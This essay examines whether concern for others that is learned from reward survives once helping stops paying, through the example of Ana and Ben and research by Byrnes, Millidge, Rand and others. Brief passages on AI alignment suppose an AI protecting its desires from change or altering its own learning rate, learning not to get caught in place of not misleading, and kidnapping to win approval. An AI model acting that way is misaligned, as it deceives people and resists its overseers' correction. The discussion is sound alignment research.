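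Shard theory also offers an explanation of why concern fades with distance. The philosopher Peter Singer asked why people who would ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child from a pond do so little for children dying far away. On shard theory, the rewards that built the concern came when a child was nearby and visible, so a child in the pond activates it strongly and a line in a charity's letter hardly does. Most moral theories have trouble justifying this pattern, but shard theory predicts it, which counts in its favor.

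The same reasoning is less encouraging for Ana. She was rewarded beside the tray, when she was hungry and Ben was upset, so any Ben-shard should be strongest there and weak on a Sunday afternoon when she has eaten. She could extend it by reflecting on it, since people draw connections between distant parts of their lives. People also adopt many of their values from what others tell and show them. But if friends tell Ana that Ben matters, and she enjoys their good opinion, food is no longer the only influence on how she feels about him.

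It is also unclear why Ben should get the credit. Just before a meal, Ana is also thinking about the rope and the moving tray, which are closer to the food than his recovery is. Pope and Turner have no formula for which of these she will keep wanting for its own sake. In the example of the smiling child, the reward comes when the child seems happy, so it is at least roughly tied to the right object, whereas Ana's food is tied to the tray's movement.

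### Altruism as a pattern of life

In 2002 the behavioural psychologist Howard Rachlin argued that people can learn altruism during their lives without any special inherited mechanism for it, not even a smile detector. His recurring example is a woman who runs into a burning building to save someone else's child. He accepted that shared genes explain much of what parents do for their own children, but he thought this woman had learned to act as she did in the same way that people learn to control their drinking.

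On any given evening, a drinker prefers another drink to refusing one, but may still prefer years of sobriety to years of drunkenness. A sober life is thus made up of refusals that each look like the worse choice on their own. Rachlin defined an altruistic act by the same two preferences and one further condition, that the act benefits a group more than the tempting alternative would. A woman who risks her life for someone else's child needs no later payment to make up for the risk. If she were counting on ten million dollars from the child's parents, he wrote, she would be no more altruistic than a bank that makes a loan. She values the whole pattern of her life and would rather risk death than break it. He compared breaking the pattern to cutting the last three minutes from a recording of a symphony, which for him would spoil the entire hour. Approval at home, school or church may sustain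 the pattern while it forms, but later the pattern continues because of its own value.

Rachlin supported the comparison with two games. In one, which he often played with lecture audiences for imaginary money, ten people each chose X or Y. Everyone got $100 for each person who chose Y, and those who chose X got an extra $300. A person always gained $200 by choosing X, but if all ten chose X they got $300 each, compared with $1,000 each if all chose Y. Audiences split about evenly between X and Y. In the other game, one person made a long series of choices. Each choice earned one point for every Y among the last ten choices, plus three points if it was X. Choosing X was again better at the moment, but always choosing X was worse than always choosing Y. Players chose Y more often when the choices came in groups of three, and people in a repeated prisoner's dilemma cooperated more when the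 rounds came in groups of four. In both cases, it seems to help if people see their choices as belonging together.

The games differ in who gets the benefit. In the solitary game, a single Y loses the player three points but earns the same player ten over the next ten choices. As Daniel Read pointed out in a commentary published with Rachlin's article, that makes it a good choice whatever pattern it belongs to. In the audience game, a single Y leaves the chooser $200 poorer and gives $100 to each of the other nine. Self-control can explain why Ana puts up with a tedious morning for her own later meals, but it gives her no reason to take Ben's into account.

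The philosopher Peter Danielson found much the same with a very simple learning program that tried whole patterns of choices and kept the one that scored best. It learned to cooperate with a partner that copied its previous move and to defect against one that always defected.

Other commentators asked why people would learn such a blunt pattern. The economist David Levine suggested a slightly more complicated habit of being altruistic except when it is obviously a very bad idea. If people fail to learn this because they calculate badly, he added, then educated people with time to think should be less altruistic than others. The psychologist Jonathan Baron gave the example of voting. Ballots are secret, so a person could easily learn that voting for other people's good earns no thanks and treat it as an exception. Rachlin had seen the difficulty, and agreed that soldiers who can follow an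 abstract principle can also tell a battlefield from the schoolroom where they learned it. Since some of them follow it in battle anyway, he concluded that the pattern must have become valuable in itself. But this is the step that needs explaining, and the philosopher J. McKenzie Alexander, who liked the general approach, complained that Rachlin said too little about how a pattern first learned for external rewards comes to be valued for itself.

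George Ainslie and Nick Haslam rejected the comparison with discipline. They argued that the woman may run into the fire on impulse because she cannot bear to imagine the burning child, and that she may be neglecting a duty to her own family by doing so. If altruism depended on learned farsightedness, young children would show none. Ainslie and Haslam think people find sharing others' feelings rewarding in itself. Richard Schuster, who studies cooperation in rats, thought company could be a reward too. He let rats choose between earning a sweet solution alone and earning it by running back and forth in step with a partner. The solution came equally often either way, but 39 of 50 rats preferred to work with the partner. If people also find company rewarding, food was not Ana and Ben's only reward in the mornings.

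Randolph Grace, Anthony McLean and Orn Bragason proposed that a benefit to another person can itself strengthen the helper's behaviour, and that this effect weakens as the social distance between them grows. On this account, the child's survival is at least what matters to the rescuer. Rachlin's woman instead wants to maintain a way of living, and rescuing the child is one way to do that. She would be very reliable, but she values a fact about her own life. But to explain why the child's survival should be rewarding, Grace and his colleagues had to assume that reward generalises from oneself to others, which is close to Millidge's idea and needs its own evidence.

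### Where a desire comes from and what it is about

If reward did give Ana a new end, someone might still object that she is really after the reward. Justin Garson, a philosopher of science, addressed this objection in 2016 by separating two doctrines that are both called psychological hedonism. According to inferential hedonism, people ultimately desire only their own pleasure and freedom from pain. According to reinforcement hedonism, people can ultimately desire all sorts of things, but a desire takes hold only through its association with pleasure or pain. Garson recommended accepting reinforcement hedonism and rejecting inferential hedonism. Pleasant meals could then fully explain why Ana wants Ben to recover, even though she wants his recovery for its own sake.

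Mill's account of money describes how a desire takes hold, but he did not keep this separate from the question of what desiring something is. He held that desiring a thing for itself is the same as finding the idea of it pleasant, and that people who love virtue for its own sake do so because having it pleases them or lacking it pains them. Yet the pleasure may depend on the desire. Ana, for example, may be pleased that Ben has recovered because she wanted him to.

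Timothy Schroeder went further in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and developed the view with Nomy Arpaly in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). They use "reward" for what triggers the brain's learning signal, whereas this report uses it for the signal itself. On their theory, to desire something for its own sake is for one's brain to treat it as a reward in their sense, so that perceiving or thinking that it has come about helps to drive the signal. Desires normally cause pleasure and action, but these effects are not what makes something a desire. If the thought that Ben is well drives Ana's learning signal in this way, then she wants him to be well, and the role of reward is evidence that she cares about him, not that she is secretly selfish.

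On their theory, the 0.9 is not yet a desire for Ben's recovery, however much it feels like one to Ana. In the formula for the error, food enters as reward, while Ben's recovery enters only as the value of the next situation. Temporal-difference learning changes the values but not the reward term, which the genome or the programmer has fixed. Brains may not separate reward from value as clearly as the formula does. Dopamine seems to signal the whole error, which doesn't distinguish an innate reward from a rise in learned value. Perhaps a situation that has produced large errors often enough can begin to work as a reward in its own right. Mill's example of misers suggests that something like this happens with money.

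But money still buys things for Mill's misers, Allport's mother still has her child, and Ana has so far eaten after nearly every recovery. Her wish for Ben to be well will have become an end in itself only if it lasts after the food stops, and the learning that raised its value from 0 to 0.9 can just as easily lower it.

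## Whether learned concern survives when helping stops paying

Suppose the food tray breaks for good. Ben still has bad days and Ana still knows how to comfort him, but comforting him no longer leads to a meal. According to *Social drives 1*, a brain promptly unlearns any desire that has stopped predicting reward, so Byrnes would expect her interest in Ben's feelings to fade.

In the exchange with Zarncke, he argued from his own life. Throughout his childhood, driving was illegal, dangerous and taboo for him, so he didn't do it. When he was old enough, he started driving without hesitation and didn't feel it was wrong. He dropped his childhood bedtime, hobbies and political beliefs in the same way. People who wear winter coats at home take them off in the tropics, and an adult who finds a toy train on a lunch plate doesn't eat it just because plates usually hold food. Anyone who thinks kindness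 spreads from situations where it is rewarded to situations where it isn't has to explain why these other habits don't spread.

The examples are better evidence about how people behave than about what they want. Byrnes presumably never wanted to stay out of the driver's seat for its own sake, and few people wear a coat in January because they love the coat. A closer comparison would be something a person came to like through its rewards and could still like without them, such as a football club that used to win. Plenty of fans stay loyal to a losing team for decades, but they also have friends in the stands, so their loyalty doesn't prove that a learned liking can last without any reward.

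### How quickly a value fades

A simple error-correction rule gives a rough idea of the speed. Let comforting Ben have a learned value of 1 on the day the tray breaks. After each morning, Ana's brain moves that value a tenth of the way towards the reward she actually got:

new value = old value + 0.1 × (reward − old value).

The reward is now 0, so the value falls by 10% each morning and is 0.9ⁿ after n mornings. It falls below 0.5 after 7 mornings (0.478) and below 0.1 after 22 (0.098). If her brain moved the value halfway to 0 each morning, it would fall below 0.1 after 4.

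Under this rule, further meals don't raise the value once it has reached 1, so it would fade as fast after a partnership of ten years as after one of ten months. Some of the value can also remain. Suppose the time and trouble of comforting Ben amount to 0.3 on the same scale. After 12 mornings the value is down to 0.28, so Ana stops comforting him. Her brain then gets no more evidence about what comforting brings, so the value stays at 0.28. She might still pat his shoulder in passing, but she wouldn't give up a morning for him.

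Real animals unlearn less neatly than the simple rule predicts. Ivan Pavlov found that dogs that had stopped salivating at a signal often started again after a rest, so they had not lost the old learning. Animals that used to get food only some of the time also tend to keep trying longer once the food stops than animals that always got it, perhaps because they are used to runs of failures. The simple rule predicts that they would give up sooner, since their learned value starts lower. Ana's interest in Ben could therefore last longer than three weeks and revive briefly after a holiday, but this would only slow the decline.

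### What could keep it going

Ana might never find out that she no longer needs to comfort Ben to get food. Suppose the tray still works, but Ben has become steady enough to pull whether or not she comforts him. She comforts him every morning and food follows, so the value stays at 1. She would have to skip a morning to learn otherwise. Byrnes accepts that habits can survive like this. He gives the example of someone from a religious community who stays religious by default until they move to the city, live with atheist roommates and think of living differently. But he doesn't think this explains kindness, because everyone has at some point considered not doing a kind thing. A person who can plan can also question the habit without first breaking it. If Ana is running late one morning, she can wonder whether Ben would pull anyway.

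The value would also last if Ana stopped learning. With a learning rate of 0 instead of 0.1, it would stay at 1 however many mornings passed without food. Many language models are in roughly this position, since their training ends before anyone uses them, but adult brains generally keep learning.

Helping might also still be rewarded occasionally. If food follows one morning in five, the value settles at around 0.2 instead of 0, and Ana will keep comforting Ben as long as that outweighs the effort. The value is still just an accurate forecast of food, so it would give her no reason to sit with him on a day when she knew that somebody had locked the tray away.

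Finally, an agent that understands how it learns could protect its current desires. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes writes that he has always avoided cigarettes because he doesn't want to get addicted. He calls this deliberate incomplete exploration, which means avoiding a situation because the reward there would change one's desires. An AI might go further and alter its own learning rate. Byrnes also imagines a man halfway through a years-long disarmament project who refuses a drug that would leave him blissfully content with the world as it is, because the project would suffer. *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain like model based RL AGI* (2023), also by Byrnes, describes a supervillain who threatens to blow up the moon. Someone who loves the moon wouldn't respond by tampering with their own mind until a paper circle on the ceiling seemed to be the moon,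 because that wouldn't achieve what they want now, which is to save the moon.

Ana could do something similar. If she notices that she is starting to care less about Ben and regrets it, she might save her chocolate for the mornings she spends with him. But she would do this only if she already wanted him to be well for his own sake. If she values his recovery only because it predicts food, she has no reason to keep valuing it once it stops predicting food, because accurate predictions help her get food. Self-protection can therefore preserve terminal concern, but it can't explain how she came to care about Ben for his own sake.

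Byrnes considers it a very strong default that advanced AI will protect its desires from change, but not a certainty, since people often welcome changes in their own desires and say they have grown wiser. This self-protection may not favour kindness. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* raises the possibility that if an agent has both goals about how the world turns out and a desire to be honest or helpful, the goals will eventually squash that desire.

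### Too much learning or too little

*Perils* treats the fading of desires as half of a dilemma for anyone who builds an AI that learns as a brain does. Reward keeps adjusting what such an AI wants, which Byrnes calls sculpting. The longer this continues, the more closely the AI's desires fit the reward, including any loopholes. If people's approval triggers the reward, for example, an over-sculpted AI could learn to get approval by kidnapping their families. The obvious remedy is to stop the adjustments early, at least for some desires, but this can cause under-sculpting, where the AI keeps desires it formed from limited experience. Which desires it keeps may depend on accidents of training, and the concepts behind them may lead to strange judgments in new situations.

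Ana could go wrong in either way. If Ben pulls just as hard when he is frightened, and frightening him takes less time than comforting him, then with more learning she will come to frighten him instead. If her desires stop changing before she discovers this, she will go on wanting Ben calm. But she has only ever needed the kind of calm that gets him to the rope, and it isn't clear whether she would object to sedating him.

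Byrnes doubts that learning passes through the right desire on its way to the wrong one. If it did, stopping it in time would leave Ana caring about Ben. An AI that gets into trouble for misleading people could learn not to mislead them, or it could learn not to get caught. Byrnes is fairly sure it would first learn not to get caught, because getting caught is what directly annoys people. By the same reasoning, Ana would learn to want Ben to pull before she learned to want him to be well, since his pulling leads more directly to the food.

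He nevertheless thinks evolution has found a way to pause some of the updates that would erode concern for others. He imagines a being who offers him a small bubble tea for his spouse if he lets it vaporise a planet of happy aliens. He would refuse, even though nobody would ever know and the aliens could never retaliate. He thinks this is because merely thinking about their suffering triggers punishment in his brain. A part of the brain learns to recognise people with the help of innate detectors for faces, voices and touch. He proposes that it learns only while somebody is physically there, but still responds to thoughts of people when nobody is. So time away from a friend doesn't teach the brain to stop minding the friend's pain.

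Byrnes compares this to a fear of spiders. The idea of a spider sets off alarm, the alarm seems to confirm that spiders are dangerous, and thousands of harmless encounters may fail to correct it. He thinks brains exempt certain reactions from correction, so some can last after they stop being rewarded. But he sees no reason why a wish for Ben's recovery that grew out of food rewards should be exempt. His account of the exemption is still a hypothesis, and if brains exempt more than he supposes, Ana's wish could last.

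### Whether kindness ever stops paying

Zarncke questioned whether the driving example applies to kindness. Byrnes started driving because he correctly predicted that his situation had changed, whereas being nice to people brings good results almost everywhere. Someone who moves from a religious town to a big city may find that quoting the Bible no longer earns approval, and will stop, but being nice still works there. Zarncke suspects that people who have lived in varied communities develop a more general morality because kindness kept working in all of them.

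Besides the driving example, Byrnes mentioned that adolescents are notoriously unmoved by their parents' well-being, even while they still benefit from it. Zarncke thought that other priorities might get in the way at that age. He also pointed out that many psychopaths grew up in abusive homes where kindness brought them nothing, and many behave well in stable surroundings with strong social feedback. This supports his claim that conduct follows experience, but it doesn't show that rewarded cooperation produces genuine care, because Byrnes is worried about people whose kindness depends on feedback.

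If Zarncke is right, the rewards for helping seldom stop completely. If Ana is kind to Ben, he may remember it and lend her money next year. That could explain why so many people stay kind throughout their lives, but it doesn't explain why anyone helps a dying stranger or gives money anonymously.

Barnett's internalised moral rules could cover such cases, since people are supposed to keep them even when breaking them becomes safe. Byrnes objected that people don't moralise most of the things they find useful. It is usually a good idea to wear shoes that fit or use a bookmark, but nobody thinks it wicked not to, and a person whose book is too fragile for a bookmark feels no guilt about doing without one. Byrnes thinks useful conduct becomes a matter of right and wrong only where other people may judge it. He infers that most people have an innate drive to follow the norms of those they admire,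 and he later linked this drive to Approval Reward. The *Shulchan Aruch*, a sixteenth-century code of Jewish law, fits his theory rather well, since it makes even the order of putting on shoes a matter of communal rules.

In reply, Barnett narrowed his claim. He said that only some useful conduct becomes moral, probably the conduct that people are taught to see in moral terms. He also suggested a deeper reason, which is that people will more readily leave their belongings with someone who thinks theft is wrong than with someone who merely finds it unprofitable. He thinks the principles can change, and expects that if slaughtering animals became illegal and taboo, most people would eventually think it wrong.

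Teaching alone might produce the pattern that Byrnes describes, so the pattern doesn't prove that the drive is innate. Parents lecture children about hitting because it hurts somebody, and they have no such reason to lecture them about bookmarks. But it is unclear why a lecture would make a child care about hurting others instead of just teaching the child what brings punishment. An innate liking for approval would explain that, but food alone doesn't.

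Following a moral rule is also different from caring about Ben. Ana might believe that it's wrong to abandon a workmate, and sit with him every morning feeling only boredom. But rules can lead to concern. Byrnes asked about someone who condemns a distant genocide because their friends do, and who then writes to politicians about it. Barnett answered that most such people really care to some degree, though few would give up much for the victims.

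### Generosity after twenty minutes of cooperation

Byrnes thinks learned kindness fades quickly, while Barnett thinks it fades slowly. Experiments by economists and psychologists are relevant to how fast it fades, and many of them test the social heuristics hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, people turn whatever usually works in daily life into a rule of thumb, apply it by default in unfamiliar situations, and drop it if they stop to think. Jeremy Cone and David Rand, in *Time Pressure Increases Cooperation in Competitively Framed Social Dilemmas* (2014), treat over-generalisation as central to the hypothesis, so the cooperation it describes resembles the kind of kindness that Byrnes rejects.

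Peysakhovich and Rand (2016), in *Habits of Virtue*, tried to create such habits in the laboratory. They had 96 people at Harvard play repeated prisoner's dilemmas with a series of partners. For 44 of them, the chance of another round was 7/8. The payoffs were T = 5, R = 4, P = 1 and S = 0, so a selfish player had reason to cooperate only if that chance was at least (5 − 4) / (5 − 1) = 0.25. For the other 52, the chance was only 1/8 and T was 6, which raised the threshold to 0.4. Most people in the first group learned to cooperate, and most in the second learned to defect. After about 50 rounds, which took less than 20 minutes, everyone played one-off games with anonymous partners.

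In the dictator game, people from the cooperative setting gave away 22.7% of their money, compared with 9.5% for the others. The experimenters had adjusted the starting sums so that the cooperators didn't begin with more money. They then repeated the test online with 237 Americans, who gave to people who had played no part in the earlier games. Those from the cooperative setting gave 27.4%, and the others gave 16.5%. In another laboratory experiment, with 122 people, those from the cooperative setting also spent more on punishing selfish behaviour towards third parties.

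Rewarded cooperation affected what people did for strangers who could do nothing for them in return. But every group had practised either cooperation or defection, so the difference could come from cooperators becoming more generous or from defectors becoming less so. Christoph Engel's 2011 review of dictator games found that people give about 28% on average, which suggests that the difference came mostly from defectors becoming less generous. Peysakhovich and Rand expected that Americans with no training would behave like their cooperative group, in which case practising cooperation made hardly anyone more generous.

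The participants also answered three trick questions that test whether people stop to think. The setting affected generosity among the 65 people who got at least one wrong, but had no significant effect among the 31 who got all three right. This looks like habit, because if people had come to care about strangers, a moment's thought shouldn't have removed the concern. The experimenters measured generosity only immediately after the training.

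Arechar, Kouchaki and Rand (2018), in *Examining Spillovers between Long and Short Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma Games*, studied what happens when cooperation stops paying. Each of their 168 participants played 25 rounds of long games, with a 7/8 chance of continuing after each round, and 25 rounds of short games, with a 1/8 chance, in one order or the other. When people moved from the long games to the short ones, cooperation at first fell only from 48% to 40%. It then declined over the remaining rounds, and it was lower overall than among people who had played the short games first. When people moved from the short games to the long ones, cooperation rose immediately from 18% to 55%. Some cooperation therefore carried over, but only for part of an hour-long session.

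Arechar and colleagues also had everyone play a dictator game at the end. People who had just finished the long, cooperative games gave 18.95 units out of 100, and people who had just finished the short ones gave 19.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Unlike in *Habits of Virtue*, everyone had played in both settings, so this wasn't an exact repeat. But if twenty minutes of rewarded cooperation made people more generous, those who had come straight from it should have given more. Both groups gave about 6 units less than they had at the start of the session.

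Habits of giving formed outside the laboratory may wear off too. In *Experience with anonymous interactions reduces intuitive cooperation*, McAuliffe, Forster and colleagues (2018) had people visit the laboratory twice and decide each time how much to share with anonymous strangers. People gave less on the second visit, but cooperated as much as before in tasks where cooperation could benefit them. McAuliffe writes in *Would you behave cooperatively if nobody was watching?* that when a shop clerk asks him for a dollar for charity in front of other customers, he says yes, and has done so often enough that he no longer thinks about it. In the laboratory, nobody thanked people for giving or disapproved when they gave little, and some people noticed this after one session. He leaves it open whether those who still gave on the second visit valued generosity more or were just slower to learn.

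The carry-over lasts longer in some settings. Lefebvre and Stenger (2020), in *Short- & long-term effects of monetary and non-monetary incentives to cooperate*, temporarily rewarded or punished people according to what they paid into a common fund. When the incentives ended, contributions didn't immediately fall to the level of a group that had never had any, and they held up better after rewards than after punishments. Lefebvre and Stenger suspect a delayed form of reciprocity, in which people return earlier good treatment, which would be neither care nor blind habit. Peysakhovich and Rand add that daily life doesn't stop after 50 rounds. Institutions that reward cooperation every day can keep renewing a habit that would otherwise fade within the hour. But Byrnes also predicts a habit that needs constant renewal.

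### Fast and slow decisions

If kindness to strangers is a habit that reflection can override, people should be kinder when they decide quickly. Rand, Joshua Greene and Martin Nowak reported in 2012 that people under time pressure contributed more to a common fund. In 2017, Samantha Bouwmeester and colleagues published results from 21 laboratories that repeated one of these experiments. Among all participants, those under pressure contributed 0.37 percentage points less than those who had to wait, practically no difference. Among participants who kept to the time limits, those under pressure contributed 10.37 points more. But about two thirds of the people under pressure missed their deadline, and the minority who met it may have been more cooperative to begin with.

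Later work has not settled the matter. In 2016, before the replication appeared, Rand pooled 67 studies and found 17.3% more cooperation when experimenters encouraged intuition in games where players couldn't gain by cooperating. In 2020, Amanda Kvarven and colleagues pooled 82 experiments with 29,315 participants and found a much smaller effect, which disappeared when they left out six experiments that prompted people to rely on emotion. But Isler, Maule and Starmer reported in *Is intuition really cooperative?* (2018) that time pressure did increase cooperation in tests that dealt with missed deadlines and other weaknesses of earlier tests.

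In *Rethinking spontaneous giving* (2016), Valerio Capraro and Giorgia Cococcioni object that applying an everyday rule to an unfamiliar game may itself take effort, because a person first has to notice that the two situations are alike. They also found that people leaned towards selfishness under extreme time pressure. In *Models inconsistent with altruism cannot explain the evolution of human cooperation* (2016), Myrseth and Wollbrant criticise a mathematical model that supporters of the hypothesis have used. They argue that the model is unsuitable for deciding whether real people cooperate by intuition, because altruists can't survive in it.

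The evidence for fast, habitual kindness is therefore weak. Even strong evidence would have given only limited support to the idea that Ana cares about Ben, because under the hypothesis people drop the habit once they see that it doesn't benefit them.

### A cartoon character's good luck

In most of these experiments, people earned money from a partner's choices and learned little about how the partner felt. Yi Zhang and Leor Hackel came much closer to Ana's situation in *Reward Association With Mental States Shapes Empathy and Prosocial Behavior* (2025), which reports four online experiments with 1,500 American adults. According to Wachtel's *How the Brain Learns to Care*, participants watched a cartoon character go through ordinary ups and downs, such as playing with a dog or falling off a bicycle. After each scene, a number on the screen showed whether they had gained or lost. For some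 participants, the character's happiness was followed by gains, and for others by losses.

Participants who had gained when the character was happy later reported more empathy for the character in new scenes, even without a reward. They also worked harder for rewards while looking at the character's happy moments. In the last experiment, they chose gift cards for the character and sometimes lost points if they picked one the character liked. They were more likely than other participants to pick it anyway, or they hesitated longer before choosing something else.

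This is the best evidence here that Ana could come to feel something for Ben because his good moods brought her food. The participants' feeling carried over to new situations, and it could influence a choice that required a sacrifice. But the comparison group had learned that the character's happiness was bad for them, so part of the difference may be empathy that this group had lost. All the participants were also adults who already had whatever innate social rewards people have, so the pairing may have directed an existing capacity for sympathy towards this character rather than created one.

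It is also unclear how long the feeling lasts. Wachtel calls the effect subtle and writes that the connection remains strong after the rewards stop, but mentions no later test. Under the simple rule above, a value of 1 is still 0.59 after five unrewarded scenes, so a feeling that lasts a few scenes is compatible with Byrnes's prediction. A test of Ana's case would have to run for weeks without any reward for the character's happiness.

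### Toddlers and toys

Reward can also weaken an existing willingness to help. Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello showed this in 2008 with a small group of 20-month-olds. An adult repeatedly failed to reach an object that the children could hand over. The first few times they helped, some children got a small toy, some got praise and some got no response. When all the children were then given more chances to help without toys, those who had received toys helped about half the time, while those who had received praise or no response helped more than three quarters of the time.

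The error-correction rule predicts that toys should raise the value of helping and that their absence should bring it back to where it started, but these children ended up helping much less than children who had never received a toy. Warneken and Tomasello concluded that toddlers have their own motive for helping and that material reward can undermine it. Perhaps the children began to see helping as something one does for toys. They may also have been annoyed that the toys had stopped.

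Katharina Ulber, Katharina Hamann and Tomasello found a similar effect in 2016 with 96 three-year-olds. Children who had received material rewards for sharing equally were later less willing to share when it meant giving up something of their own than children who had received praise or a neutral response. The experimenters ruled out that the children were retaliating against a partner who had stopped rewarding them. Payment can also make adults and older children less helpful. *Self-Reported Voluntary Blame-Taking* cites an experiment in which volunteers collected less for charity when they received a small payment than when they received none, while a large payment made no difference.

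Warneken and Tomasello tested the toddlers in a single session, so their experiment can't show whether the damage lasts. It also doesn't prove that the toddlers cared about the adult, since a child may simply enjoy joining in or seeing a task completed. But the children who got no response went on helping, so their motive did not depend on the toys. Ana may also have liked Ben somewhat before the first meal, and months of food could have weakened that liking.

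## Whether feelings about oneself spread to other people

So far, Ana has valued Ben's good mood because meals followed it, and this kind of value tends to fade when the meals stop. But she also has strong feelings about her own joys and injuries, and she might come to feel similarly about Ben's even if nothing in her genome rewards her for his welfare. Her brain might treat his pain like hers because it represents the two in similar ways. Or she might come to enjoy his joy because it so often comes just before her own.

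### One concept of a burnt hand

Beren Millidge argues for the first possibility in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*. The innate circuits that issue reward produce only a few simple signals, while the cortex can represent an enormous number of situations. Ana can't experience all of them to find out how good each one is, so her brain has to learn a general rule from those she has experienced and apply it to new ones, including those she only imagines when planning. Millidge calls this rule a learnt reward model.

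The cortex compresses situations into an internal code, in which similar situations have similar codes. A single concept of a burnt hand can serve for anybody's hand. A brain that kept separate concepts for "my burnt hand" and "someone else's burnt hand" would need at least twice the storage and twice the experience. So in Ana's brain, "Ana has burnt her hand" and "Ben has burnt his hand" probably share much of their code. If the rule gives similar values to similar codes, some of the badness of Ana's burns will spread to Ben's, even though Ben's burns have never hurt her.

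As a toy example, suppose the code has only three entries, "hurt", "me" and "Ben", and the value of a situation is the sum of the entries that apply. Ana burns her hand, which brings a reward of −1, and her brain splits this equally between "hurt" and "me", so each is now worth −0.5. The first time Ben burns his hand, her brain values the event at −0.5 for "hurt" plus 0 for "Ben", so she minds even though nothing has happened to her.

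Further experience corrects the values, but not completely while the code has only three entries. The table assumes that all four situations are equally common. The third column shows the values closest to the true rewards, measured by total squared error. The last column shows the values after the code gains a fourth entry, which applies only when Ana herself is hurt.

| Situation | Reward to Ana | Value with three entries | Value with four entries |
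|---|---|---|---|
| Ana is hurt | −1 | −0.75 | −1 |
| Ana is fine | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Ben is hurt | 0 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Ben is fine | 0 | +0.25 | 0 |

With three entries, Ana still prefers Ben fine to Ben hurt by 0.5. She also prefers herself fine to herself hurt by only 0.5, so she minds his burns exactly as much as her own, which is true of hardly anyone. With four entries, she gets everything right and doesn't mind his burns at all. A brain that separates the two situations imperfectly would fall somewhere in between, so how much real people mind each other's burns depends largely on how well their brains separate the two.

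Millidge expects empathy to increase with others' similarity to oneself. People do empathise more with members of their own group and with species closely related to ours. Natural selection could also have produced this pattern, though, since helping relatives and allies spreads one's genes. He also suggests that larger and more powerful learning systems may have wider empathy, but grants that they may draw finer distinctions too. In the toy version, a finer distinction ends Ana's concern.

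### Tofu, feta and Ahmed

Byrnes thinks adult brains easily distinguish their own experiences from other people's. *Against empathy-by-default* compares this to telling tofu from feta. Both are foods that look alike and can be eaten with a fork, but adults know they are different and form a separate opinion of each, so nobody likes feta because they like tofu. "I am eating tofu" and "my friend Ahmed is eating tofu" are also alike in some ways, but only the first involves a taste, a full stomach and a need to chew. A brain has to tell them apart to predict what will happen next. Once it can, Byrnes argues, it can learn to give one a high value and the other none. The same goes for "I am comfortable" and "Ahmed is comfortable".

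Byrnes concedes that feelings about oneself might briefly spill over to other people. A child who loves tofu may like the look of their first piece of feta until they taste it or someone explains that it isn't tofu. A baby who likes hugs might likewise enjoy seeing someone else hugged, but Byrnes doubts that this would last five minutes. He also concedes a lasting overlap in meaning. Thinking of Ahmed's happiness and feeling happy oneself will probably keep using some of the same neurons, and Byrnes suspects that evolved social instincts make use of this. By itself, the overlap would let Ana understand what a burn is like for Ben without making her want to prevent it.

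Flinching is harder to fit into this picture. Byrnes still cringes when he sees someone take an unexpected punch in the stomach, even though the punch never lands on him. He argues that his brain hasn't learned to stop because failing to brace for a real blow is much worse than flinching needlessly. Even if a flash in the corner of the eye comes before a blow only 2% of the time, it is worth tensing up every time, because avoiding one serious injury justifies some 50 needless flinches. A false alarm should therefore change the reflex very little. Byrnes treats judging whether a thought is good or bad differently. He guesses that the brain devotes something like 10,000 times as many neurons to it, enough to handle much subtler differences.

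Millidge's own account allows for this split. He attributes flinching and similar bodily reactions to a learning system centred on the amygdala, and the motive to help to another system that learns from reward. He thinks both systems make the same mistake about other people, but one could stop making it before the other. For example, Ana could wince at Ben's burns all her life without ever going to any trouble to prevent one.

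Readers of Millidge's essay raised further doubts. One pointed out that if you pick up someone's love of chocolate, you probably learn that chocolate is good for you to eat, not that it is good when they eat it. If there is only one bar, that makes you rivals. Another reader feels disgust when forced to think about how hamburger meat is made, but likes burgers and so avoids the thought. Ana could likewise avoid the unpleasantness of Ben's tears by leaving the room.

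### What could stop the correction

When Millidge published his argument, Byrnes objected that each time Ana sees Ben eat chocolate and her brain predicts some for her, none arrives, and the error should weaken the prediction. Millidge agreed that this often happens, since people become less sensitive to others' strong experiences after seeing many of them. He suggested that where empathy lasts, another part of the brain may check whether the feeling concerns a friend or an enemy and then issue a real reward or punishment. Shared joy and delight in an enemy's misfortune could both come from the same raw signal.

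This answer preserves the effect, but such a circuit would itself be an innate social reward, much like Byrnes's Sympathy Reward. Millidge's spillover would still explain where the circuit gets its information, but no longer why the concern lasts. Byrnes mentioned a different possibility that would need no extra reward, in which the brain detects that it is simulating someone else and withholds the error signal. He admitted that he didn't know how the detection would work, and he found Millidge's proposal equally short on detail.

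How people respond to enemies provides some evidence that the initial response to others' suffering survives childhood. Millidge describes a study that recorded the brain activity of Israeli-Jewish and Palestinian-Arab adolescents. Both groups at first responded to suffering on either side, but then the response to the other side fell and the response to their own side rose. Genes can't specify in advance who the enemy will be, so Millidge infers that people learn the suppression. He adds that mass killings usually follow a long campaign to dehumanise the victims, which would be unnecessary if people already felt nothing for them. An uncorrected spillover could produce this pattern, but so could an innate reward that learning suppresses.

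*Why Does Empathy Have an Off-Switch?* suggests why empathy might be the default. For apes that live in groups, few things matter more than predicting other apes, and their brains evolved circuits for it. Humans later used the same circuits to predict themselves. The brain therefore stores the prediction that a companion will be happy in the same place as predictions about its own happiness, and another circuit reads that prediction and produces the feeling. The essay compares this to two computer programs writing to the same memory address. A person feels what others feel unless a signal stops that circuit from reading the prediction, as happens with enemies.

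The essay adds that this arrangement resembles tit-for-tat, a strategy for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that cooperates first and then copies the partner's last move, so natural selection would have favored it. The essay calls its central step speculation and acknowledges a puzzle. Working out what others think seems to take deliberate effort, whereas feeling with them seems automatic, and one would expect the reverse if the feeling depended on the working out. The appeal to evolution also changes the argument. If natural selection keeps the shared address in place because it is advantageous, then the genome is protecting Ana's concern from correction, a possibility Byrnes has always allowed.

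Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, sometimes sides with Millidge because he thinks the brain has few innate drives. Byrnes sets out his differences with Cannell in *My take on Jacob Cannell's take on AGI safety*, which includes Cannell's replies. Cannell regards the brain as one general learning system driven mainly by curiosity and empowerment, meaning the urge to keep many future options open. Children soon discover that their parents' hidden mental states greatly affect what happens to them. They try to influence those states just as they try to control their own limbs, and Cannell thinks the pursuit of status grows out of this. Byrnes believes people have a separate innate drive for status.

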